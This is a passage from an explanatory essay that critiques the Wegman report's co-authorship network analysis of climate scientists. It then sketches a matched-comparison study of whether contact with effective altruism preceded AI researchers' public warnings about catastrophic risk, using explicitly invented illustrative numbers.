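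The first network contained Mann and the people who had written papers with him. In *Adventures in social network analysis*, the economist John Quiggin, blogging as John Q (2006), joked that its main finding was that Mann had co-authored papers with all of his co-authors. Wegman's team also highlighted a "clique" of seven researchers who were all linked to each other. Quiggin found all seven on a single 2003 paper, which had 13 authors. In the same way, anyone who started from the co-authors of Bostrom or Hinton would find that person at the centre of AI risk research.

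Wegman's team built a second, better network from the 75 authors who had published most on past climates. Mann was still prominent, but several groups had no direct link to him, and one group of five had no link to anyone else in the network. This counts against the idea of a single circle of friends. The team didn't compare climate science with any other field, so nobody could tell whether climate scientists collaborated more closely than, say, chemists.

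Wegman and colleagues had much better evidence of dependence in their chart of 12 major temperature reconstructions, which showed that many used the same tree-ring and other records. For AI, the equivalent would be a chart of which experiments and arguments each worried scientist cites.

The team had no such support for its suspicion that friends were going easy on each other in peer review. A network of co-authors doesn't show who reviewed whose papers or how strictly. Kathleen Carley, an expert on network analysis, said of the later journal article that "no data is provided to support this argument", according to LSE's Grantham Research Institute. Grist (2011) reported that she also complained that the article was vague about how its authors chose the papers they analysed.

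A statistics journal published that article in 2008 and retracted it in 2011. According to the retraction notice, reproduced in Retraction Watch's *Climate science critic Wegman reprimanded by one university committee* (2012), the first page and a half contained text from Wikipedia and two textbooks. Wegman's lawyer denied that Wegman had plagiarized, and Wegman blamed a student. His university found plagiarism in the article and reprimanded him, but found no misconduct in the report to Congress.

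The retraction doesn't prove that the analysis was wrong, because the copied passages were background material. The analysis was weak because it started from Mann. Its conclusions were also odd. According to *Climate study gets pulled over plagiarism* (2011), Wegman and his co-authors thought results would be less biased if senior scientists wrote with their own former students instead of with each other. But a student has more reason than a senior rival to go along with a professor.

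Even perfect network data couldn't have shown whether the hockey stick graph was right. After the hearings, the scientists at RealClimate complained that the discussion had left out what the statistical criticism meant for the result. To find out, someone had to correct the statistics and check whether the graph changed, much as Berkeley Earth later rechecked the thermometer record.

### Designing a better measure for AI risk

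Other network studies avoid parts of Wegman's mistake. *Coauthorship and Citation Networks for Statisticians* (Ji and Jin, 2014) used every research paper in four leading journals over about ten years, so it didn't have to put anyone at the centre. *Exploring Structural Dynamics in Retracted and Non-Retracted Author's Collaboration Networks* (Sharma, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compared people who wrote retracted papers with people who wrote papers that were not retracted. A study of AI risk would need a neutral starting list, a comparison group, and dates, so that it counts only contacts that came before a statement.

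The list could include everyone who had published at least five papers at the main machine learning conferences by the end of 2013, before *Superintelligence* came out. Most of these people have probably never said anything in public about extinction, and they belong on the list because researchers would need them as a comparison group to tell whether the contacts of worried researchers were unusual.

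Next, someone who knows nothing about the researchers' contacts or grants would look for each one's first public statement that AI could cause a catastrophe. They would need to define such a statement in advance, because the definition can change the answer. If the question Russell asked in his 1995 textbook counts, he spoke before he cited Yudkowsky. If only an explicit warning counts, his first was a 2014 article, four years after the edition of the textbook that cited Yudkowsky.

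The study would then record each researcher's earlier links to effective altruism and the writers who influenced it:

- grants from EA-aligned funders
- citations of a fixed list of works, such as Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's
- contacts, including co-authors, students, people thanked in papers and conferences attended

For Bengio, the 2017 grant and his student Krueger would count, but the later donations to LawZero would not.

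Whenever a researcher spoke out, the study would pick four others who had not yet done so and who were similar in age, speciality, country and number of citations. Here is what it might find for contacts, using invented numbers:

| | Earlier contact | No recorded contact |
|---|---|---|
| 100 researchers who spoke out | 30 | 70 |
| 400 similar researchers who had not | 60 | 340 |

Of the speakers, 30% had a contact, compared with 15% of the others. To test whether chance could explain this, a computer would repeatedly pick one person at random from each group of five, treat that person as the speaker, and count the contacts. It would find an average of 18 contacts among the 100 pretend speakers, and 30 or more in fewer than 1% of attempts, so luck would be a poor explanation for the difference.

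The table also gives a rough idea of how much contact mattered. Among people without a contact, 70 spoke and 340 stayed silent. At that ratio, we would expect about 12 speakers alongside the 60 silent people with a contact, but there were 30. If contact caused the whole difference, it would account for about 18 of the 100 warnings.

Contact with effective altruists might not be the cause of researchers' worry, because worried people may seek each other out. Contacts that researchers didn't choose would therefore be better evidence. Sociable people may also have more contacts of every kind and receive more invitations to speak. The study could check for this by counting links to an unrelated group, such as climate scientists. If the speakers had more of those links too, their links to effective altruists would be weaker evidence of influence.

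The same method would work for sceptics. A researcher could date each person's first public dismissal of the danger and look for earlier jobs at AI companies, corporate grants and unworried co-authors. These records would not provide the correlation between errors that the effective-number formula requires.

### What the records would miss

Hinton's 2015 conversation with Bostrom became public only because a reporter was following Bostrom. Krueger's early talks with Bengio left almost no record until people described them later. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié learned about the subject by reading, and wrote no paper citing what he read. People also pick up ideas from podcasts, films and colleagues at lunch, and may not remember where an idea came from.

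These gaps could make the speakers look much more independent than they were. If public records show only half of the real contacts in both rows of the table, then 60 of the 100 speakers and 120 of the 400 others actually had contact. The number who spoke without any contact would drop from 70 to 40, and the number of warnings that contact might explain would rise from 18 to about 43.

Interviews would help to estimate how much is missing from the public record. The study's organisers could ask a random sample from both rows what they had read and whom they had talked to, then compare the answers with that record. They would have to question the silent researchers as carefully as the famous ones, since someone who has given many interviews about their change of mind has had far more practice at recalling what led to it.
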